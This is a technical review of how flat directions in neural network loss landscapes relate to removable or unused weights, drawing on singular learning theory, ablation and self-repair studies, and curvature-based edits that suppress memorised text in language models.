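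If no weight setting fits perfectly, several different functions might share the lowest loss. Watanabe excludes this case by assuming that all the best weight settings give the same distribution. The one-weight network violates this assumption because all values of t give the same loss, but different values give different outputs.

The loss can also be a poor guide when the best function is unique. In one of Watanabe's examples, the data form a round Gaussian cloud centred on the origin of a plane. The model is a cloud of the same shape whose centre must lie at

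(a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)).

This curve comes closest to the origin at (0, 1), where a = 0. Near that point it almost follows a circle around the origin, so moving the centre along the curve barely changes its distance to the data. The loss rises by a⁴/2, while the divergence between the best model and the moved one rises by about a²/2. At a = 0.1 these are 0.00005 and 0.005. At the best model, the loss has zero curvature and the divergence has a curvature of 1.

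Watanabe also states a condition that excludes such cases. Near the best weight settings, the rise in loss must be at least some fixed positive multiple of the divergence from the best model, so a small rise in loss guarantees a small change in predictions. A perfect fit satisfies the condition with a multiple of 1, but no positive multiple works in the example. The condition also affects some results in learning theory. Where it holds, the gap between a Bayesian learner's expected loss and the best achievable loss shrinks as 1/n, but in the example it shrinks as n^(−2/3). A language model of finite size does not match the distribution of human text exactly, so it lacks the guarantee that comes with a perfect fit.

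### Networks that are not at a minimum

A network always reproduces its own outputs, so it is at an exact minimum of its own behavioural loss even if its training was incomplete. The training loss, however, usually still has a small slope. Huang and colleagues tested how much this difference matters on four small recurrent networks, each with 4,611 weights. The networks had learned to remember the last nonzero signal on each of three channels. From each network, they took 300 steps along flat directions, choosing the flat direction in which the training loss rose fastest.

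When the team defined flatness by the training loss and corrected the weights after each step to reduce that loss, it still rose about tenfold. The remaining slope contributed 100 to 1,000 times as much to the change in loss at each step as the curvature did. When they used the behavioural loss for both purposes, the training loss stayed within 10 per cent of its original value. At each starting point, the Hessian of the training loss also had several hundred negative eigenvalues, while the Hessian of the behavioural loss had none. The test was a deliberate worst case, and the slope would have less effect along a typical flat direction.

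The problem may be less serious for estimates of the learning coefficient than the formal definition suggests. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) break the distribution of sequences into patterns called modes and show that the estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends on the data. In practice, an estimate describes a simplified distribution without the weak modes. This helps explain why estimates can be reliable for a network that is not strictly at a minimum of the true loss. The estimates therefore already include a tolerance, even if no one chose it, and the inverse temperature, a setting of the sampling procedure, controls how fine it is.

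### How much difference to tolerate

Bushnaq and colleagues want an explicit tolerance because training leaves noise in a network. They give the example of a transformer trained on modular addition, where removing some parts improves the loss. If two such networks match once these parts are gone, they would like to count the networks as implementing the same function even before the removal. They therefore define the learning coefficient at a chosen tolerance ε:

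λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε,

where V(ε) is the volume of weight settings whose loss is below ε. If V grows as ε^λ, this formula returns λ. For other shapes the result changes with ε.

The loss 0.01w² + w⁴, under which a single weight counts as one effective parameter or as half of one, is the case c = 0.1 of their illustration:

L(w) = c²w² + w⁴.

The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴, so the changeover happens near ε = c⁴. When ε is well below c⁴, the allowed interval of weights is about 2√ε/c long, and when ε is well above c⁴, it is about 2ε^(1/4) long. The 2024 paper gives the changeover as c^(1/4) and the smaller interval's length as 2√ε/c², but neither follows from its loss.

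The error is large in practice. For c = 0.1, the correct changeover is near 0.0001 and the printed one is about 0.56. Writing w for the edge of the allowed interval, the exact coefficient is

λ(ε) = (c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²).

The effective parameter count is twice this value. For c = 0.1 it falls as follows:

| Tolerance ε | Edge of the interval | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.99 |
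| 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

At a tolerance of 0.01, the weight counts as about half a parameter. Under the printed formula it would count as one, because 0.01 would be far below the changeover.

A tolerance also depends on how the difference between outputs is measured, and the squared difference between logits is only one choice. Bushnaq and colleagues allow any measure that is never negative and is zero only when the outputs are identical, and they suggest the KL divergence for language models. The choice affects which directions count as flat. Suppose a network gives one of two answers with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is a score. Raising s from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Raising s from 5 to 6 moves it from 0.993 to 0.998, with a divergence of only 0.0025. The squared difference in score is 1 in both cases.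 With a tolerance of 0.01 on the KL divergence, only the first change would count, even though the computation behind the score has changed by the same amount in both.

In a set of image classifiers, Huang and colleagues counted a direction as flat if a step of 1 per cent of the weights' overall size raised the behavioural loss by at most 0.05. The share of flat directions grew with the width of the network and shrank as the number of image categories increased. Both trends held at the other tolerances they tried, so comparisons between networks may depend less on the choice of tolerance than the count for any one network does.

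### What is compared, and on which inputs

Comparing outputs instead of losses still uses the same inputs. The definition that Bushnaq and colleagues gave in 2024 averages only over the training dataset.

A small probe set also creates output-preserving directions. With n inputs and m outputs, the condition J(x)v = 0 gives at most nm equations. To compute the behavioural recovery rank in their experiments on handwritten digits, Matveev and colleagues used 10,000 images and ten outputs, which gives at most 100,000 equations. Their largest network had 152,970 weights, so at least 52,970 independent directions preserved its outputs on those images to first order, whatever the network had learned. Adding inputs can only remove directions from this set. Some directions, including those from the architecture's symmetries, remain for every choice of inputs.

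Networks that agree on a probe set can still differ in their internal activity and in how they behave on other inputs, as the recurrent networks of Huang and colleagues show. The original networks stored each of the eight possible memories as a fixed point, a pattern of activity that stays the same until a new signal arrives. The team moved along flat directions of the behavioural loss and reached a network whose activity kept drifting within eight separate regions while its outputs stayed correct. Another network reached this way did the task with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy, but its memories faded when the pauses between signals were longer than usual.

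For the two-weight network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, w₂ is as free under the behavioural loss as under the training loss if the probe set is the training set. The derivative of the output with respect to the weights, J(x), is (x₁, x₂), which is (1, 0) or (−1, 0) on every training input, so J(x)v is zero on all of them when v = (0, 1). If the probe set consists of (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), the Hessian has 2/3 and 1/3 on its diagonal, and w₂ is no longer free. The added input doesn't need a label, because the behavioural loss uses only the original network's output. Under the 2024 definition, however, w₂ still counts as free, because (0, 1) is not in the training data.

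## Flat, removable and unused are different properties

A direction is flat if the outputs barely change when the weights move slightly along it. Removing the direction means setting the weights' component along it to zero, which is often a large step. A flat direction may therefore not be removable, even if it follows an exact symmetry that keeps the outputs the same on every possible input. Neither flatness nor removability determines whether the weights are in use, which depends on whether anything they compute reaches the output.

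### Removing a flat component

A network that multiplies its input by a and then by b computes f(x) = abx. With a = 2 and b = 0.5 it outputs x, as does every network with weights (2c, 0.5/c) for a nonzero c. The tangent to this curve at (2, 0.5) is (2, −0.5). Adding t times this tangent to the weights multiplies the output by 1 − t², as in the attention head reduced to two weights. The direction is therefore flat to first order, and a step of t = 0.1 changes the output by only 1 per cent.

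To remove the direction, one subtracts the part of the weights that lies along it. The dot product of (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) is 3.75 and the squared length of the direction is 4.25, so that part is

(3.75/4.25) × (2, −0.5) ≈ (1.76, −0.44).

The remaining weights are about (0.24, 0.94), and the output falls from x to about 0.22x. Removal is a step of t ≈ −0.88, far outside the range where the flatness at t = 0 is informative. Following the curve instead of the straight line would preserve the output, but no point on the curve has a = 0 or b = 0.

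The damage depends on where along the curve the network happens to be.

| Weights (a, b) | Weights after removal | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | x |
| (2, 0.5) | (0.24, 0.94) | 0.22x |
| (10, 0.1) | (0.002, 0.2) | 0.0004x |

At (1, 1) the flat direction is (1, −1). The weights have no component along it, so removing it is harmless. Both weights are still essential, since setting either to zero makes the output zero.

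Weight decay pushes a network towards the balanced setting, where a² + b² is smallest. This setting is also the most robust to noise. If independent noise of variance s² is added to both weights, the average squared error in the product ab is s²(a² + b²) + s⁴. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks in general, where a and b are matrices. They found that networks computing the same function can have almost arbitrary hidden activations, and constructed one whose activations trace the outline of an elephant. Networks that are robust to noise in their weights have much less freedom, because the similarities between their hidden activations must reflect the task. Removing flat components may therefore do less harm in a well-regularised network, but one would first have to check that its weights are balanced.

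Removal is much safer when a direction is free because of an unused activation. In the two-weight network, setting w₂ to zero changes nothing on the training data. Removal is also safer when the activations are linearly related. Bushnaq and colleagues show that the free directions then span a plane, and moving any distance within it leaves the training outputs unchanged. In the earlier example with f₃ = f₁ + f₂, removing the component along (1, 1, −1) changes neuron 1's weights from (1, 0, 2) to (4/3, 1/3, 5/3), but the sum for activations (1, 2, 3) is still 7. This holds only on inputs that satisfy the relation, so a direction that is removable on the training data may not be flat on other inputs. The symmetry of abx holds on every input, even though its flat direction is not removable.

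### Weights that are free to vary but in use

Suppose a hidden neuron has an output weight of 3, and we replace it with two copies that have the same incoming weights and output weights of 1 and 2. The network's outputs stay the same on every input, as they would for any two output weights that add up to 3. The direction (1, −1) in these two weights is therefore flat for steps of any size. It is also removable, because subtracting the component along it turns (1, 2) into (1.5, 1.5), which still add up to 3.

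Both neurons are still used, however. At (1.5, 1.5), each supplies half of the pair's contribution, and deleting one without adjusting the other loses that half. Only the division of the total between the neurons is arbitrary, so an explanation can leave out that division but still has to include the pair.

Training can produce exact copies of neurons, at least in small networks. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks with up to five hidden neurons and no biases. Between 10 and 30 per cent of the random starts ended with duplicated neurons. Adding biases eliminated almost all of these solutions.

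The team also found a less obvious structure, which they call a channel to infinity. Along a channel, the incoming weights of two neurons approach each other while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling, but so slowly that the channel looks like a flat minimum. As the two neurons become more alike, the pair comes to compute a function that neither computes alone.

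An example with one input shows how. Let σ(z) = ln(1 + e^z), a smooth version of ReLU, and give the two neurons output weights of 100 and −100:

100σ(1.005x) − 100σ(0.995x) ≈ xσ′(x).

The difference between two nearly equal functions, multiplied by a large number, approximates a derivative. Here σ′(x) lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate on x, so the pair forms a gated linear unit, which engineers often build into networks deliberately. At x = 2 the pair outputs about 1.76. Doubling the output weights and halving the gap between the incoming weights barely changes this output, so the loss is nearly flat along the channel.

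The channel's direction is almost entirely (1, −1) in the two output weights, with a tiny compensating change in the incoming weights. Removing the weights' component along it therefore sets both output weights to about zero and deletes the whole unit. Deleting only the second neuron is worse, raising the output at x = 2 from 1.76 to about 214. The computation therefore depends on the weights' component along a nearly flat direction.

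Martinelli and colleagues found that training from ordinary random initializations reached channels on every dataset they tried, and did so more often when the target function was rough. Their networks were small and fully connected. They expect large models to have channels too, but have not measured how common channels are there.

### Directions that are free only one at a time

At the origin of the loss w₁²w₂², either weight can change without affecting the loss, but only while the other stays at zero. Bushnaq and colleagues call such free directions interacting. Subtracting both free directions from the two weights would leave no effective parameters, but the volume of low-loss settings gives a count of one. Directions that are flat individually may therefore not be removable together.

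The same loss describes a network with a spare part. Suppose either of two parts can produce a required output of 1, and let u₁ and u₂ be the fractions removed from each. If the output is 1 − u₁u₂, the squared error is u₁²u₂². Removing either part completely leaves the error at 0, but removing both raises it to 1. Deleting one part at a time would therefore show that each is removable on its own, but not that the network can do without both.

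According to Bushnaq and colleagues, this cannot happen when two modules of a network share no variables, because moving along a free direction in one cannot affect a free direction in the other. If the first module feeds the second through a few activations, this holds only for directions in the first that leave those activations unchanged. At a tolerance of ε, a connecting weight smaller than about √ε is weak enough to ignore.

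### Redundancy in trained networks

Researchers test a component's importance by ablating it, or replacing its output with zero or an average value. Zeroing an attention head's output has the same effect as setting its output matrix W_O to zero, so it directly tests whether those weights are removable. In many language models, other components partly compensate for an ablated one, which is called self-repair.

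The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The prompt mentions Mary and John, then says that John gave a drink to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowered the margin between the correct and the competing name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

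Gong and colleagues prove that, in an otherwise intact network, a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, in the derivative of the output with respect to it, and in the effect of removing it alone. Their method compares the effect of ablating each head before and after removing the name movers. It ranked a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact network. The ranking was no better than chance when the team first removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage. Finding a backup this way therefore requires already knowing which part it backs up.

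Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair comes from components that always counteract a signal from earlier in the network, in proportion to its strength, and not from dormant parts. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to a score and a later neuron, the counterweight, subtracts half of whatever the first one adds. The net effect is 2, so deleting the first neuron lowers the score by 2 instead of 4. The smaller drop looks like compensation even though no dormant part has switched on.

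They tested the idea on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The team weakened and then reversed the signal in these neurons and measured how the contributions of later components changed. For 68 of the 81 components the signal could reach, the contribution plotted against signal strength was nearly a straight line, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between, accounting for 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model.

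This is good evidence against a switch in those components, but it comes mostly from a single task, and the team had selected components that write words related to truth. The backups in GPT-2 small also partly fit the account. They already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, and their contribution grew steadily as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test on this task followed the linear law, and all seven acted as counterweights. Under this account, the weights behind self-repair are always in use, and ablating the main component seems to do little damage because it also reduces the opposition from other components.

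Opposition between components seems to be common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer added something that pointed partly the same way as the missing contribution, most clearly in early layers. They caution that such large changes put a model in states that never arise in normal use. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so the pattern cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads.

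Where the correction is strongest, the next layer subtracts about one unit for every unit added, cancelling the change almost exactly. A weight change that affected only what a layer writes in those directions would probably have little effect on the output. The loss could then be nearly flat because another layer cancels the change, even though the weights still affect what their own layer writes.

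*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that every circuit has a substitute. It describes removing the circuit for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, from four models. Repeating the original search on what was left found almost nothing that could replace the circuit, though a backup spread thinly over many connections could have escaped the search.

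### Same outputs, different steps

A network can also contain two ways of producing the same answers. This happens in grokking on modular addition, where a general method eventually replaces memorisation. The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, which draws on an analysis by Neel Nanda and colleagues, notes that the circuit for the general method starts to form almost as soon as training begins. But for a long time memorisation determines nearly all the outputs, so the loss mainly reflects how well the network has memorised.

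Suppose memorisation alone gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99. The training loss is then about 0.01, and the general method can lower it by at most that much. An analyst who ignores loss changes below 0.02 could therefore count the directions that build the general method as flat. But they cannot have been exactly flat throughout, because the post attributes the circuit's growth to a small component of the gradient that pointed towards it.

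The post concludes that a basin, a region of low loss around a solution, need not correspond to one algorithm. A commenter replied that points in the same basin must share their intermediate representations, not just their outputs on the training data. By that standard, each new piece of circuitry moves the network into a different basin, and a network partway through grokking runs a third algorithm that contains parts of both the memorizing and the generalizing ones. The two sides mostly agree about what the network contains but disagree about what makes two algorithms the same.

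That disagreement affects whether two networks with identical outputs can differ in mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires it to match the network's internal steps.

If a mechanism is whatever determines a network's function, two networks that give the same output on every input have the same mechanism. The settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) of the network abx then differ only in irrelevant detail. This definition supports the argument for discarding flat directions, and it is enough if the goal is only to predict what an unmodified network will output. Even under this definition, one can't set the flat component to zero, because that changes the function.

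If a mechanism is the series of internal causal steps, identical outputs do not determine which mechanism produced them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues construct a network with feedback and a chain without it that have exactly the same input-output relation at a fixed delay, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

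Ordinary training produces such differences too. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy. They then replaced the activations of chosen hidden units with those from another input to see which units carried the answer. The smallest set that carried the answer at least 90 per cent of the time had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in one.

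Networks can differ in their internal activity and still take the same steps. For example, rescaling the hidden value in abx only changes its units. Some of the linear networks that Braun and colleagues describe differ more substantially, because they carry irrelevant parts of the input into the hidden layer and then cancel them before the output.

Internal steps are also harder to identify than outputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a small network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several incompatible algorithms fitted the network, and each matched more than one part of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, so a single circuit can have several interpretations. Anyone claiming that two networks share a mechanism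 in this sense therefore has to specify the level of abstraction.

The internal steps do matter once someone changes the network. A network with a perfectly dormant backup and one without it could give the same outputs on every input, but only the first would keep working if someone removed its main heads. Further training can also make equivalent networks behave differently. For the same error in the output, a small step of gradient descent changes the product ab about twice as much at (2, 0.5) as at (1, 1). An explanation that omits everything the function doesn't depend on could predict the outputs of all these networks correctly and still be wrong about how ablation or fine-tuning would affect them.

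## Rare behaviour within the training data

The loss and the behavioural loss both average over inputs, so changing weights that matter on only a few inputs may barely affect either loss, even though the network needs those weights for some training examples.

### Frequency times sharpness

Suppose a direction has curvature k on a fraction p of the inputs and zero curvature on the rest. Its average curvature is

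p · k + (1 − p) · 0 = pk.

The average thus mixes how often a direction matters with how much it matters when it does.

| Direction | Inputs affected | Curvature on those inputs | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and strong | all | 10 | 10 |
| Common and weak | all | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Rare and strong | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.0001 |

The last two directions have the same average curvature. A step of length 1 along the weak one raises the loss by 0.00005 on every input, a negligible amount. A step of the same length along the rare one raises the loss by 5 on each input it affects, enough to cut the probability of the correct next token from 0.9 to about 0.006. Both directions count as flat at a tolerance of 0.01. The loss on the affected inputs could rise by 1,000 before the average loss rose by 0.01.

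The direction behind the rare behaviour isn't exactly flat, so a small enough tolerance would keep it. But that tolerance would also keep every weak direction with the same average curvature, and Meterez and colleagues found no gap in the tail of the spectrum at which to set the cutoff. Using the behavioural loss instead doesn't solve the problem because it is also an average.

Text contains a great many rare things. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) works out the effect for a linear classifier with many classes. The last layer of a language model is similar, with each possible next token as a class. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of q, the curvature for the weights of class c is approximately

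π_c · q(1 − q) · (average of xxᵀ over inputs from class c),

where π_c is the frequency of the class and x is the input vector. If the model predicts two tokens equally well from similar inputs, and one is a hundred times as common as the other, its weights have a hundred times the curvature. The approximation requires a large number of classes and fails for the very rarest.

Training may still have determined these weights, despite their low average curvature. In a simplified problem from the same paper, each class has its own weight and its own quadratic loss, and the total loss is the sum of these losses, each multiplied by its class's frequency π. Gradient descent with step size α multiplies a weight's distance from its best value by 1 − απ at each step. With α = 1 and a frequency of 1 in 100,000, about 90 per cent of the distance remains after 10,000 steps. Sign descent, a simplified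 version of the Adam optimiser commonly used for language models, moves every weight by the same amount whatever the class's frequency, so it can fully train a rare mechanism whose average curvature is tiny. Premise 2 of the argument for discarding flat directions can therefore fail when "flat" means flat to within a tolerance.

Averaging can also hide the shape of the loss on rare inputs. *Escaping Saddle Points for Effective Generalization on Class-Imbalanced Data* (2022) studied image classifiers trained on many examples of some classes and few of others. The loss on a rare class curved downwards in some directions, but the Hessian of the average loss did not reveal this. The largest curvature was also much higher for the rare class than for a common one.

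### Ordering a weight matrix by average curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya, Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested what the low-curvature part of a language model does.

Their method applies to one weight matrix W at a time. Let a be the activations entering the matrix on some input, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers coming out. For an output direction u and an input direction v, changing W along the matrix uvᵀ changes the loss at the rate (u·g)(v·a). The method measures curvature by the average square of this rate:

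E[(u·g)²(v·a)²].

The team computed g using next tokens sampled from the model's predictions instead of the correct tokens. The average is then an entry of the Fisher information, which is the Hessian (the curvature) of a behavioural loss, namely the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the changed model's.

A large matrix has too many weights for the team to compute and decompose its full Fisher information. They used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

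E[(u·g)²(v·a)²] ≈ E[(u·g)²] · E[(v·a)²].

K-FAC needs only two matrices, the average of ggᵀ and the average of aaᵀ, which the team estimated from about 20 million tokens of training text. If uᵢ is an eigenvector of the first with eigenvalue λᵢ, and vⱼ is an eigenvector of the second with eigenvalue μⱼ, the component of W along uᵢvⱼᵀ has estimated curvature λᵢμⱼ. The components sum exactly to W.

The K-FAC approximation can understate the curvature of specialised components. Suppose u·g and v·a both equal 1 on the same thousandth of the inputs and 0 on all others. The exact curvature is 0.001, but K-FAC gives 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth. Rare mechanisms can therefore rank even lower under K-FAC than they would by their true average curvature.

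Earlier studies measured curvature one example at a time, and so associated memorisation with high curvature. If a network has memorised a passage exactly, a small change to the relevant weights destroys the recall, and the loss on that passage jumps. Averaging over a dataset can make the directions used for memorisation flatter than those shared by many examples. Suppose 1,000 examples share a direction with curvature 1, and each also has a private direction, which affects only that example, with curvature 100. The shared direction has an average curvature of 1, while each private one has an average of 100/1,000 = 0.1. Merullo and colleagues write that private directions "largely cancel in the average", but "are diluted" would be a better description, because the average is of squares, which are never negative and so can't cancel.

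The team first checked whether memorised text produced stronger activations than other text along the low-curvature directions. At the input to one late layer of their language model, its activations were 23.1 per cent stronger along the half of the directions with the lowest curvature. Along the tenth with the highest curvature, the activations of other text were 26 per cent stronger.

### Removing the low-curvature part

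To edit a matrix, the team ranked its components by curvature, λᵢμⱼ, kept the largest until they made up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. If the λs are 3 and 1 and the μs are 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60 per cent of the total of 20, so keeping 60 per cent of the curvature deletes the other three components.

To second order, deleting a component raises the loss by ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², where Cᵢⱼ is the component's size in the matrix. The ranking leaves out Cᵢⱼ, so it orders components by curvature, λᵢμⱼ, rather than by this predicted increase in loss. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an outside project to reproduce the study, proposes comparing the study's ranking with one based on λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ².

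Merullo and colleagues edited layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model whose training data are public. In each layer, they kept 60 per cent of the curvature in two of the matrices in the MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. They then tested whether the edited model could still recite two sets of passages that the original model almost always completed word for word. For passages from the training data, the model received 64 tokens and had to produce the next 48. For historical quotations, it had to produce the last eight tokens.

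The table compares the edit with two alternatives. Given a set of passages to be forgotten, BalancedSubnet learns which weights to switch off. The SVD edit uses no data. It splits a matrix into components ordered by size and deletes the smallest.

| Measure | Original | K-FAC edit | SVD edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation, training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
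| Exact recitation, quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

None of the methods had used the quotations. The K-FAC edit needed known memorised passages only to choose its layers and settings, but it suppressed far more of the quotations than BalancedSubnet did.

Perplexity rose from 19.04 to 22.84. Because perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, this means the average loss rose by about 0.18. The removed part was therefore not strictly flat. It accounted for as much as 40 per cent of the curvature in the edited matrices, as estimated with K-FAC.

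The SVD edit did about as well on both sets of passages without measuring curvature, so the recitation results for this model don't show that curvature is what identifies memorised text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's largest components may line up with the most common activation patterns, but did not test this. In a smaller model with 1 billion weights, K-FAC did better on the quotations, leaving 27.7 per cent recitation compared with 39.6 per cent for SVD, at a similar perplexity.

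The effects on other tasks show more about what the removed part contained. The next table gives the K-FAC-edited model's accuracy as a share of the original's for each of the team's groups of tests.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the edited model kept 83 per cent of its accuracy when it had to answer from memory and 95 per cent when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. It had evidently lost some of the facts but could still find answers in a text.

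Accuracy fell most for less frequent kinds of fact. It fell by 78 per cent of its original level for naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city. This is to be expected if low curvature partly reflects rare use. However, the frequency ordering is only approximate, because the team took it from an earlier model with different training data.

In mathematics, the edit mostly damaged calculation. One word problem involved adding 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model reproduced the original's reasoning word for word, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on a test of multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2 to 11.6 per cent, a larger relative drop than the range given in the table. But accuracy on evaluating Boolean expressions, which combine true and false statements, rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent.

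General damage to the model doesn't explain this pattern. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit did, but it kept 90 per cent of the original accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the K-FAC edit kept 66 per cent.

### Networks trained on known noise

It is hard to say which memorised content in a language model is useful. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with 86 million weights after giving 10 per cent of the training images random labels. No general rule predicts random labels, so the classifier could only memorise them.

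They edited the first and last layers, keeping 75 per cent of the curvature. On mislabelled images, the classifier gave the memorised label 3.5 per cent of the time, down from 81.6 per cent, and the true label 66.5 per cent of the time, up from 10.5 per cent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent, whereas the SVD edit raised it only to 67.8 per cent. A classifier trained without random labels reached 77.2 per cent, so the edit undid part of the harm from those labels.

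Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) came closest to an independent replication in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. They studied networks small enough to compute each layer's Fisher information exactly, without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. Keeping only the top 45 directions in the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on photographs but less than 30 per cent of it on noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image recovered together as the team restored directions, so no cut-off separated the photographs from the noise.

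The choice of inputs also mattered in a second experiment, in which the team gave 10 per cent of the photographs wrong labels. When they edited all the layers together, the top directions favoured the true labels only if the team had computed the Fisher information on correctly labelled photographs. When they computed it on the full training set, the separation disappeared, although it remained in some individual layers.

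Bernstein and colleagues also used a quantity that separates p from k. Let cᵢ be the curvature that input i contributes along a direction. For n inputs, the participation ratio is

Ψ = (Σ cᵢ)² / (n Σ cᵢ²).

If a fraction p of the inputs contribute k each and the others contribute nothing, Ψ is (npk)²/(n · npk²) = p. The average curvature is pk, so dividing it by Ψ gives k. For the three directions in the first table, Ψ is 1, 1 and 0.00001, so it can be used to distinguish the weak direction from the rare one, while the average curvature cannot.

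In the first layer of the classifier trained with noise images, Ψ fell roughly tenfold from the highest-curvature directions to the lowest. Photographs contributed most at the high-curvature end, and noise images at the low-curvature end. When some photographs had wrong labels, the correctly and wrongly labelled ones contributed in the same proportion at every level of curvature. Low curvature is therefore not a reliable sign of memorisation, even when we know which training examples are noise.

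Weak but useful features can also have low curvature, as Bernstein and colleagues show in a linear model that they can solve exactly. Each input has r informative features and d random "barcode" features, which help to identify the example but say nothing about the answer. Some training labels are wrong. With a limited number of examples n, the fitted model uses the barcode to reproduce the errors. Deleting the barcode features after training lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

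(variance of the label noise) × d/(n − r − d − 1).

With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 100 barcode features, the reduction is about 11 per cent of the noise variance.

This calculation assumes that the barcode features are known, but an edit based on curvature has to find them from the data and can confuse them with weak informative features. In the same example, each barcode feature has a variance of 1, and an informative feature with a variance below about 1.32 becomes mixed up with them. Removing the low-curvature directions then removes useful information too. Keeping every direction works best when few labels are wrong, but when many are wrong, removing some directions helps. Removing too many makes the predictions worse.

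### Noise, or facts and arithmetic

One reading of these experiments is that a network consists of a general algorithm plus noise, and that the noise lies in the flatter directions. This reading best fits the classifiers with random labels and an experiment in which Bernstein and colleagues trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The transformers first learned to infer new rules, then got worse at it as they memorised the training rules. Removing low-curvature directions from one MLP recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules but worsened performance on the memorised ones. The same edit to an attention layer only made performance worse.

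Even in these cases, the "noise" affects the outputs, and it explains why the classifier gave the wrong label to 81.6 per cent of the mislabelled images. Someone studying how the classifier recognises dogs can ignore the noise, unless they also want to know why the classifier called a particular dog a teapot.

The language model results suggest instead that the flatter directions hold facts and arithmetic that an explanation must include. No general algorithm produces the name of a company's chief executive, so the network has to store it. An explanation that leaves out the weights storing that name can't account for the network's answer, even if people rarely ask the question.

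Arithmetic is harder to classify. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums or learned narrow rules for them, or that it may use a precise mechanism that text rarely requires. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) supports the second possibility and contrasts it with earlier work that found a collection of heuristics in specific neurons.

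Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (May 2026) describes such a mechanism in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The mechanism represents a number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and adds the remainders for each divisor separately. The model also uses it for dates. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Changing the sum inside the model also changed the predicted month, but only with signals many times stronger than normal.

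This work shows that a model's arithmetic can be systematic, though it studied a different model from the one that Merullo and colleagues edited and did not measure the mechanism's curvature. A general method for addition and a list of memorised sums would have the same average curvature if they were equally sharp and each mattered on one token in 100,000. The drop in arithmetic performance after the edit therefore doesn't show which of the two the edited model used.

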